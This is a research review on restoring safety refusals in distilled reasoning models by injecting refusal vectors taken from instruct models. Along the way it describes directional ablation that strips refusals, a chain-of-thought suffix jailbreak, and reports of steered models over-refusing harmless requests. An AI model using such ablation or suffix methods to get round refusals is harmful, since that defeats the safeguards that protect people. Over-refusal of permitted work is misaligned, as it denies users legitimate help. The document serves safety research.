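# Restoring refusals in distilled reasoning models with refusal vectors taken from instruct models

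## The models, the vectors and the loss of refusals

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. The strongest reasoning models are large and expensive to run, so developers often make smaller ones by reasoning distillation, which means fine-tuning a smaller model to reproduce reasoning traces collected from a strong one. The smaller model becomes much better at mathematics and code, but it also tends to refuse fewer harmful requests than a related instruct model, which its developer trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones.

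The obvious remedy is safety re-fine-tuning, which means training the reasoning model further on safety examples. Another proposal requires no training. Inside an instruct model, the difference between requests it refuses and requests it answers appears as a fairly stable vector. An engineer can compute this vector in the instruct model (the source model) and add it to the reasoning model's internal activations while that model (the target model) runs. This is called a transferred vector, whereas a native vector comes from the same model it steers. Adding the vector is meant to restore refusals, but it could also worsen reasoning and cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, which is measured by the false refusal rate. No published study appears to have run exactly this test with refusal vectors and reported the effects on both reasoning and false refusals, so the evidence for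 the method comes from experiments that each cover part of it.

### The residual stream and the chain of thought

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens and keeps one running vector of activations for each token. This is the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then

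$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP step works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Since each layer only adds to a running sum, an experimenter can add another vector at any layer, and the later layers will process it like the rest of the sum.

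A chat model receives the user's words inside a template. A few fixed markers, called the post-instruction tokens, follow the instruction, closing the user's turn and opening the assistant's. In an instruct model, the next token is the first word of the reply, so a refusal has to form at that boundary. In a reasoning model, the CoT comes first. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that the decision to refuse could then occur before the CoT, anywhere within it, or at the transition from CoT to answer. A vector read at the last template token of an instruct model therefore comes from a position with no exact counterpart in the reasoning model, where several hundred words of reasoning separate that token from the answer.

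### How to compute a refusal vector

The standard recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who worked with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token. The refusal vector at layer $l$ and position $i$ is the difference between the two averages:

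$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

The length of the refusal vector is the distance between the two averages. The refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is the same vector scaled to length one.

This gives one candidate for every pairing of layer and position. Llama-3 8B Instruct, with 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, has 160. To pick one, Arditi and colleagues used 32 further instructions of each kind and a quick proxy for refusal: the log-odds that the reply begins with a token that typically opens a refusal (for Llama-3, the "I" of "I cannot"). For each candidate they computed

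- a bypass score, the average proxy on harmful instructions after they removed the direction from the activations;
- an induce score, the average proxy on harmless instructions after they added the vector;
- a KL score, the change in next-token probabilities on harmless instructions after they removed the direction.

They discarded candidates with an induce score of zero or less or a KL score of 0.1 or more. They also discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might only promote the word "I". They then chose the remaining candidate with the lowest bypass score.

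This procedure optimises for switching refusals off. A repair needs to switch them on, but the procedure only requires a vector's induce score, which measures this, to clear a threshold. The vector chosen for Llama-3 8B (layer 12) clears it easily with a score of 7.7, while the one for Llama-3 70B (layer 25 of 80) scores 0.13, the lowest of all 13 models. Anyone who wants to use an existing vector to add refusals to a model of that family has good reason to repeat the selection, optimising for the induce score.

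In the same work, Arditi and colleagues define the two interventions that recur throughout the literature. Activation addition replaces $x$ with $x + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and added the vector at its layer of origin, at all token positions. Directional ablation replaces $x$ with $x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$ at every layer and position, which removes the component along the refusal direction. Ablation lowered the refusal score of Llama-3 8B Instruct on harmful requests from 0.95 to 0.01. Addition made chat models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

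The yoga example is good evidence that the vector causes refusals. It also illustrates a problem with using the vector to restore them. Adding the same vector for every input shifts harmless activations towards the region where harmful ones normally lie. Gated steering tries to avoid this by varying the strength of the addition with the input, so that harmless requests are left nearly unchanged.

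Later work challenges the idea that a single direction mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that cones containing infinitely many directions can mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, refusals for lack of a capability and refusals of underspecified requests. It finds that the vectors point in distinct directions, with the safety-related ones closer to one another, but that steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. If that also holds for transferred vectors, the trade-off will depend less on the choice of direction than on the steering coefficient or the gate.

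### Harmfulness and refusal are different vectors

The difference-in-means method contrasts harmful with harmless prompts. A well-behaved chat model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so the vector could track either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in three instruct models: Llama-2-Chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B.

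Deleting the post-instruction tokens from the template reduced the refusal rate for plainly harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2. The models received the whole request in both conditions, so part of the refusal seems to form only as they process the template tokens.

Zhao and colleagues then compared activations at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. The informative prompts are the ones on which a model misbehaves: harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last instruction token, the harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests even when the model had answered them, and wrongly refused harmless requests lay with the harmless. At the last template token the pattern flipped, and prompts grouped by whether the model refused. This yields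 two vectors,

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu^{\text{inst}}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\text{inst}}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu^{\text{post}}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\text{post}}_{\text{accepted}},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean activation at the last instruction token (inst) or the last template token (post). The first is the harmfulness vector. In Llama-2 the two are close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.1.

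Refusal rates alone are not enough to distinguish the harmfulness vector from the refusal vector, because adding either one can produce refusals. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness vector to harmless instructions raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and adding the refusal vector raised it to 100%. The harmfulness vector had a much weaker effect in Qwen2 and Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply-inversion test, in which they asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A vector that makes the model treat an instruction as harmful should push the answer towards "Certainly", while one that makes it refuse should push the answer towards "No". On harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness vector changed Qwen2's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at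 "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness vector changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal vector did not.

This evidence seems to establish that the two vectors do different things. It is less clear whether the refusal vector leaves the harm judgement completely unchanged, because the vector pushes the model towards words like "No" regardless, and this could hide a small shift in the judgement.

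The distinction between harmfulness and refusal affects which vector to transfer. A harmfulness vector makes a request look more dangerous to the target model, which may achieve little if the model never learned to refuse. A refusal vector pushes the model towards refusal directly. However, the labels in the literature are not always precise. For Llama-3 8B, the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues chose the fifth token from the end. This is the first token after the instruction, right next to the position where Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness, so the "refusal vector" may well be a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

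### Which model came from which

The proposal is often described as taking the vector from the reasoning model's "instruct parent". Strictly, a parent is the instruct model that was fine-tuned into the reasoning model. An instruct sibling shares only a pretrained base with the reasoning model. The base is the next-token predictor before any training to follow instructions.

Most experiments use the distilled models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released along with its large reasoning model R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned all of them for two to three epochs on the same set of about 800,000 samples, and lists their starting points in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

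| Distilled model | Starting model | Kind of start | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base, specialised in mathematics | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base, specialised in mathematics | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
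| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Only the 70B Llama was trained from an instruct model. It also had the lowest learning rate, so each training step probably changed its weights less. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is popular in this literature because it fits on one graphics card, shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 7B Qwen was trained from a mathematics model, so it does not share an immediate base with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

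Yamaguchi and colleagues give the same starting points for the 8B Llama and the 7B Qwen. They add that DeepSeek applied no reinforcement learning to the distilled models and documents no safety training for them. They also study Qwen3-8B, which its developer distilled from a much larger Qwen3 model. Qwen3-8B doesn't fit neatly into either the instruct or the reasoning category, since the same weights can answer with or without a CoT, and an experimenter could take a vector from one mode and use it in the other.

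The Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, are another natural pair for a transfer experiment. Whether either version is the parent of the other depends on the order of their training stages, which researchers should establish first.

### How much safety distillation costs

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, and tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful prompts. It measured the attack success rate (ASR), generally the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. The R1 distilled models were one of the three most vulnerable of 13 families. The most striking result was for the 70B Llama, whose ASR on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% after it.

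Li and colleagues measured that number under a prompt-suffix attack, not on plain requests. In this attack, a second language model rewrites the harmful request as the opening of a chain of thought ("Okay, I need to come up with strategies to..."), and the attacker appends this to the user's prompt. Because the suffix resembles a reasoning trace, it may work better on a model that has just learned to continue such traces, so the gap on plain requests could be smaller.

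Li and colleagues may also have compared the distilled model with the wrong starting model. They name the starting model as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek names Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later release. If the "before" figure came from the 3.1 model, some of the difference could come from the change of version.

Their scoring rule is also stricter on reasoning models. A response counts as safe only if both the CoT and the final answer are free of harmful content, so a model that writes something dangerous in its CoT and then refuses has failed. They also tested four models that can switch their thinking on and off, using another prompt set (SorryBench) without CoT attacks. With thinking on, an average of 10.8% of final answers were unsafe, compared with 16.3% of whole responses. With thinking off, 9.3% of responses were unsafe. So in those models most of the apparent penalty for reasoning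 came from the contents of the CoT. But an effect of five or six points cannot explain a rise of fifty points, and the 70B Llama very probably did lose a good deal of its resistance.

The other distilled models fit the pattern less well. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation leads to a "systematic degradation of safety alignment", but they also report that it helped two models, Qwen3-8B and the base model Qwen2.5-32B, against suffix attacks. In the detailed SorryBench results, the R1 distillation of Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 9.0% under a stronger form of the suffix attack, against 16.1% for Qwen3-8B itself in thinking mode. When the attacker wrote the first words of the model's response, the rates were similar, at 37.3% for the distilled model and 36.5% for Qwen3-8B. Distillation made little difference to the suffix attack for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which are base models and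 probably had little safety to lose.

Reasoning itself does not seem to cause the loss of refusals. The three safest models in the study, two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, are all reasoning models, and GPT-OSS had explicit safety training that taught it to reason about policy in its chain of thought.

### Where the refusals go

The composition of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples explains part of the loss. About three quarters of them are mathematics and code. The "general" category makes up 22% of the samples but only about 6% of the text by token count, because its samples are short (computed from DeepSeek's sample counts and average lengths). DeepSeek describes the non-reasoning data as covering tasks such as writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. It names no safety category, although some refusals may have come from the training data it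 reused from its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3. For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. A student model therefore trains on hundreds of thousands of difficult requests for which the right response is always to work through the problem and comply.

R1 got its safety training late, in a second round of reinforcement learning with a reward model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The reasoning traces for the 800,000 samples came from a checkpoint taken after the first round. The distilled models therefore did not learn from the finished, safety-trained R1, although people commonly say they did.

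The format itself may also cause the loss of refusals. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that an instruct model forms its refusal while it processes the template tokens. If so, distillation trains the model to open a CoT in a curious, problem-solving tone at that point instead. This might weaken the refusal signal or stop it from affecting what follows. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation separately from the effect of the data mix.

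The transfer proposal would be more likely to work if distillation breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing but leaves the recognition intact. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this when they fine-tuned instruct models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the last instruction token still clearly grouped those requests with harmful ones. Activations at the refusal position were similarly robust. But distillation involved far more training, with 800,000 samples over two to three epochs, and Zhao and colleagues claim robustness only for the narrow attack they tested.

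Refusals can be restored only in a model that once had them. R1-Distill-Llama-70B started as an instruct model with working refusals, so restoring them is a meaningful goal. The other five R1 distillations started from base models, which do not refuse harmful requests by default. R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses some of the time, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the opening sentence of its CoT can determine whether it does, but it most likely picked up these refusals from the distillation data. It never had the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares its base model, so a vector taken from that model would add a behaviour rather than restore one.

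Installing refusals may still work, because a model trained from a base model without any safety training may already contain the distinction on which a refusal vector relies. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from four chat models and compared them with the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models' activations aligned strongly with the direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. The base models therefore already separated harmful from harmless requests along the direction that safety training later used for refusal, though they did not act on the difference. Arditi and colleagues only measured this alignment and did not steer the base models, so their check does not show whether pushing a base model, or a reasoning model descended from one, along that direction makes it refuse.

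## Theory: when a vector from one model should work in another

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, took refusal vectors from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B and added them to the corresponding base models, which then refused more than 88% of harmful requests. Without steering, the three base models in the study refused 48% on average. Qwen and Gemma were trained after ChatGPT's release and may have learned refusals from ChatGPT transcripts in their pretraining data. The pretraining data of the third model, LLaMA 1 7B, predates ChatGPT. Steering also made LLaMA refuse, but directional ablation did not stop the refusals it already produced.

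A distilled reasoning model has moved further from its base, through long training on reasoning traces. The case for injecting an instruct model's vector into it has three premises:

- the two models still use roughly the same activation coordinates, because they descend from the same weights;
- the reasoning model's later layers still turn a refusal signal into a refusal;
- distillation weakened the signal but left the response to it intact.

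### Shared coordinates

The axes of a residual stream are largely arbitrary. An engineer could rotate every activation, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model that writes the same text, but a refusal vector from the original model would point in a meaningless direction in the rotated one. For the same reason, we shouldn't expect models trained from different random weights to share a refusal direction. A vector is more likely to transfer between models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because they started with identical coordinates and fine-tuning doesn't favor rotating them.

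If two models don't share coordinates, moving a vector from one to the other requires a map between their activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes training an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, then using it to transfer a vector that suppresses refusals. The mapped vector had the same effect as one taken from the target model itself. Direct transfer between closely related models assumes that this map is close enough to the identity to omit.

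Results for behaviours other than refusal suggest that this is partly true. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), persona vectors from Llama-2-7B-Chat also steered Vicuna, which is a separate fine-tune of Llama 2, and a Chinese-language fine-tune of the chat model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), however, vectors trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to improve mathematics gave the base model only 28% of the gain from vectors trained on that model itself.

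Even if fine-tuning preserves the coordinates of a model's activation space, it may change the refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with two models fine-tuned from it. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in all three, and the base model's version steered the other two about as well as their own. But the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the fine-tuned models. A general rotation of the activation space cannot explain this difference, because it would have changed the truthfulness direction too.

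A researcher can test for such a rotation by running both models on the same neutral prompts and fitting the rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other. If it is far from the identity, there is little reason to expect direct transfer to work. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which covers transfer between different architectures, gives a reason to fit only a rotation. A more flexible map could construct the target's refusal direction by itself, making the transfer look better than it was.

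### Later layers that still respond

An injected vector affects a model's output only through the later layers that process it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces this process in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. An attention head scores which earlier tokens to draw on and copies information from them. Freezing all the scores at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by only about 9%. Freezing the copied information reduced it by 64%, and removing the vector from the MLPs' input reduced it by 45%.

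The copying path and the MLPs are therefore what distillation must leave intact. For a vector $s$ and an attention head $h$, the direct contribution through the copying path is, up to a positive scale factor,

$$(s \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV}^{h},$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned weights of the normalisation step, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $W_{OV}^{h}$ is the head's combined value and output matrix. The formula contains no prompt, so a researcher can compute it in the source and the target and compare the results without generating any text. A large difference in the heads that matter most would count against the premise. A behavioural test is to steer the target with a native vector at increasing strength. If it never refuses before its text falls apart, a transferred vector is unlikely to do better.

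There is some reason to worry that the vector won't transfer. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models to refuse in three separate ways: ordinary fine-tuning, preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and fine-tuning on reasoning chains that justify each safety decision. In all three models, the reasoning-trained version had the refusal direction least like the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest causal effect on refusal came from an attention head after ordinary fine-tuning and from an MLP after reasoning training. The experiment shows that the format of the training data can change how a model computes a refusal. It doesn't show what distillation does, because DeepSeek's reasoning chains were mostly about mathematics and code, not safety.

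The later layers could also cancel the signal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), steering a chat model towards a compliant persona suppressed refusals through the late layers. Adding the refusal signal back at those layers restored refusals, but adding it back earlier did not. Distillation might create a similar persona, that of an eager problem-solver, though nobody seems to have checked. If it does, injecting the vector at an early layer could fail even though the refusal mechanism is intact.

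### A weaker signal, not a lost response

Let $p = \hat{r}^{\top}x$ be the projection of an activation onto the refusal direction, and let $g(p)$ be the probability that the model refuses at that projection. The premise is that distillation lowered $p$ on harmful prompts and left $g$ roughly unchanged. To check this, a researcher would measure $p$ in both models, vary it by steering, and plot the refusal rate against it. If the premise holds, the two curves coincide, and harmful prompts have a lower $p$ in the reasoning model. If the reasoning model's curve is flatter, or rises only at much higher values of $p$, then $g$ has changed.

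Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, measured how strongly the attention and MLP outputs at layer 13 push along the refusal direction on harmful prompts, both in Llama-2-7B-Chat and in a medical fine-tune of it. The medical model had lost about a quarter of that push. Almost all of the loss came from weaker inputs to layer 13 rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. The damage therefore lay in earlier layers, and a vector added at layer 13 would replace a signal that the layer used to receive from them.

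The premise predicts this pattern, but the medical model is a mild case. Without an attack, it still refused every request in the general safety test, though it answered about 29% of harmful medical requests. A distilled model that also answers general harmful requests may have lost much more than a quarter of the signal, or may have a different fault.

### Rules for injecting the vector

The simplest rule is activation addition, $x' = x + \alpha r$. Another sets the projection to the average value $\bar{p}$ that it takes on harmful prompts:

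$$x' = x + (\bar{p} - \hat{r}^{\top}x)\,\hat{r}, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \hat{r}^{\top}x(t).$$

For a transfer, $\bar{p}$ should come from the source model, because the target's own average is the one that may have fallen.

In a chat model, harmless prompts usually project to around zero, so with $\alpha = 1$ the two rules do nearly the same thing to them. The rules differ when part of the signal survives. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 in the source and 7.5 in the target, harmless prompts average 0 in both, and $r$ has length 10. Adding $0.25r$ returns the harmful average to 10 and raises the harmless average only to 2.5. Setting the projection to $\bar{p}$ moves every prompt to 10, which erases the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along that direction. The second rule is useful for proving that a direction causes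 refusals, but it is poor for repair unless a separate gate controls when it applies.

Chhabra and colleagues build a gate into the rule. Their method, SPECTRA, edits a weight matrix so that its output $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \beta r, \qquad \beta = \alpha\, r^{\top}\Pi h,$$

where $\Pi$ projects onto the directions that are most active on harmful prompts. The push grows with the signal already present, so harmless prompts should receive little. By the same logic, the rule has nothing to amplify in a model that has lost the signal completely.

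### What a cosine can and cannot show

The rules above assume that source and target share one refusal direction. As an illustration, suppose instead that the two directions have a cosine of 0.6 and the source vector $r_s$ has length 10. Then

$$r_s = 6\,\hat{r}_t + 8\,\hat{u},$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is the target's refusal direction and $\hat{u}$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Adding $r_s$ moves the target 6 units along its own refusal direction and 8 units sideways. A larger coefficient doesn't help with the ratio. To move 10 units towards refusal, the engineer must accept more than 13 units sideways.

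The sideways part has effects of its own. It may contain the source's tone or traces of its chat template, and the target's later layers will process it as whatever $\hat{u}$ represents in the target, which could include information needed for a calculation. A large addition also shrinks everything else in the residual stream, because each attention and MLP step first rescales the stream to a standard size.

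A cosine of 0.6 is still far above chance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, and the random controls in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona* all had cosines below 0.05 in absolute value. Even two estimates from the same model can differ. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports an average cosine of 0.96 between a reference direction and estimates from small random subsets of the same data, but only about 0.70 when the estimate came from a different dataset. A comparison between models should therefore use the same prompts for both, so that differences in data aren't mistaken for differences between the models.

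Even a cosine near 1 would show only that harmful and harmless prompts differ along the same line in both models, not that the vector causes refusals in the target. The alignment check by Arditi and colleagues showed that a base model can have this difference without it causing refusals. Du and colleagues found that effects can differ greatly even when cosines are similar. The base model's refusal vector had a very low cosine with those of both fine-tuned models, yet adding it made one of them refuse 85% of harmless requests and the other 8%.

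A low cosine does not rule out an effect either. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors from three extraction methods at the same layer of the same model. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the vectors worked through largely interchangeable circuits. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports that perpendicular directions can interact, since ablating one reduced the other's presence in later layers. The 8 sideways units in the example might therefore help or hinder refusal. Injecting the two components separately, with a random vector of the same length for comparison, would test this.

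### Layer, scale, template and timing

Fine-tuning can change which layer yields the best refusal vector, so the engineer has to choose between the source's layer and the target's. Chhabra and colleagues had the best results with the source's vector at the target's layer, though they compared the options on only one model. More generally, the choice depends on where in the model refusal fails. An early injection gives more layers a chance to act on the vector, but anything later in the model that suppresses refusals can cancel it. Nguyen and colleagues found that steering worked better at layers where the refusal direction is largest relative to the activations than at layers with the greatest causal effect on refusal. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, native steering cut attack success by 18.8 points at the first kind of layer and by 5.8 points at the second. The persona experiment suggests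 the opposite, because only a late injection worked there.

Scale matters because activations grow with depth and differ in size between models. If $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the average activation lengths at the source and target layers, a natural correction is

$$r' = \frac{\mu_t}{\mu_s}\, r_s.$$

This keeps the added vector the same size relative to a typical activation, but it does not guarantee the same effect, so most experimenters will also want to tune $\alpha$. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), which transfers vectors that suppress refusals, reports results both with the coefficient chosen in the original model and with one retuned on validation prompts. The untuned result is a stricter test of transfer, while the tuned result is closer to what an engineer would deploy. Any random control vector should get the same tuning, because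 trying several strengths gives it more chances to work too.

The chat template is a less obvious difficulty, because a refusal vector usually comes from a particular template token that the reasoning model may not have. Kissane and colleagues had a related problem with Gemma 2 9B's base model, which mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense under the chat template, so they had to alter the template. One solution is to run the source model with the target's template, though this may weaken its refusals. Another is to read the vector at the last token of the instruction, which is in both models' prompts. But Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness rather than refusal at that position, so the vector taken there may not be the refusal vector.

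Steering a reasoning model involves a choice of timing that doesn't arise with an instruct model, because a reasoning model writes a CoT before it answers. Adding the vector at every token, as Arditi and colleagues did, affects only the prompt and a short reply in an instruct model, but in a reasoning model it also affects the whole CoT and has far more opportunity to disturb the reasoning. Steering only the prompt avoids this, but the effect has to last through a long CoT. Steering only the answer may come too late, because Yamaguchi and colleagues found that holding the reasoning trace fixed removes much of the variation in whether a model refuses.

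Applying the vector at the start of the CoT looks like a sensible compromise, at least for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the first sentence often settles the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B the decision develops more gradually. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) also favours early intervention, finding that redirecting a few early reasoning steps was usually enough to keep the rest safe. Its method inserts text such as "Wait, think safely" rather than adding a vector, so the result supports only the timing. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) shows how to separate steering's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning, by steering a model while keeping the original CoT, regenerating it under steering, or removing it.

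### Parents, siblings and harmfulness vectors

All three premises are easier to defend for a parent than for a sibling. Write $\theta$ for a model's weights and $\Delta$ for a change made by training. With an instruct parent, the reasoning model is

$$\theta_{\text{reason}} = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + \Delta_{\text{distil}},$$

so it inherits the parent's refusal machinery, except where distillation overwrote it. With a sibling, both models start from the base:

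$$\theta_{\text{instruct}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{instruct}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{reason}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{distil}}.$$

The source and target models now differ by two separate changes: the training that taught the source to refuse, and the distillation that produced the target. Since the reasoning model never received the refusal training, its later layers can respond to the vector only through whatever they learned from pretraining or the distillation data. The premise that its refusal signal was merely weakened no longer fits.

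Sibling models can still share a working vector. Du and colleagues took one from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, and added it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The instruct model then refused 98% of harmless requests, compared with 100% using its own vector. Ablation transferred less well. Removing the Tulu direction left 36% of refusals on harmful requests, compared with 1% when removing the model's own direction. One possible explanation is that a model has several routes to refusal, so adding a signal to one may be enough, while ablation has to block them all. This difference favours restoring refusals, which only requires adding a vector. However, both models already refused nearly all harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence that a vector would work in a sibling that never learned to refuse them.

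The choice between a harmfulness vector and a refusal vector depends on which step between request and refusal has failed, because the harmfulness vector, unlike the refusal vector, works only if judging a request harmful still leads the model to refuse. If it does, the harmfulness vector has an advantage in a reasoning model, because the CoT might then discuss the danger and reach a refusal by argument. Injecting each vector in turn would help locate the fault. If the harmfulness vector makes the model call a request dangerous but it answers anyway, while the refusal vector makes it decline, then the link between judging and refusing has failed. If neither vector produces refusals at any reasonable strength, the fault is more likely in the later layers, and changing the source model will not fix it.

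## Evidence from probes: do reasoning models still recognise harm?

Adding a vector can restore refusals only if the reasoning model still has something for the vector to act on. At a minimum, its activations should still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers usually check this with a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's activations. For an activation $h$, the probe computes

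$$P = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The weights form a direction in activation space, much like a refusal vector. Training picks the direction that best separates the two classes, whereas the difference-in-means method simply joins their averages.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model is about to refuse. For the refusal class, they took AdvBench prompts to which the model had replied with a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" within the first 32 tokens. For the other class, they took harmless prompts and answers from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat conversations. They ran the prompt, the CoT and its closing markers through the model, and recorded the last layer's activation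 at the final token. With 256 training examples, the probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the CoT, and called its output the refusal score. The study covers models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking, Skywork-OR1, Phi-4-Reasoning and Hermes 4) and distilled models (the 7B, 8B and 14B R1 distillations, and two RealSafe-R1 models, which had additional safety training).

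In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score on harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, where the chain of thought closes. Before the drop, it was about as high as in better-aligned models of the same family. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and in some safe models the score rose at the end. Yin and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal persists through the reasoning and that something suppresses it just before the answer.

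The probe could have reached its accuracy by detecting harmful topics, because all the prompts in the refusal class were harmful and all the others were harmless. The topic stays the same throughout the CoT, so a probe that detected it would show a plateau whether or not the model was going to refuse. Yin and colleagues also trained the probe only on the final token, so its readings in the middle of the CoT are less reliable than those at the end.

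The drop is harder to attribute to topic, because the topic doesn't change at the end of the CoT. The closing markers can't be the whole cause either, since harmless prompts end with the same markers and show no drop, although their scores start lower and have less room to fall.

### The heads behind the drop

To find the cause of the drop, Yin and colleagues looked at what each attention head writes into the residual stream at the closing tokens. They applied the probe to each head's contribution $\Delta_k$ on its own:

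$$s_k = w^{\top}\Delta_k + b.$$

A low score means the head pushes against refusal. Only a few heads, scattered across the deeper layers, did so strongly. Yin and colleagues call them refusal suppression heads.

This score doesn't measure what later layers do with a head's output, so the experimenters also set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, rescaling the result to keep the activations at their normal size. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. Removing 3% of heads, which would be about 31 in an 8B Llama with 32 layers of 32 heads, brought the ASR below 10%. Without any intervention, the ASR of the 7B and 8B R1 distillations was between 19% and 38%, depending on the test set.

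The ablation is better evidence than the probe readings because it changes the model's output. It suggests that these models can still refuse and that part of the network suppresses refusals. If so, adding a vector at the closing tokens could offset the effect of the suppression heads.

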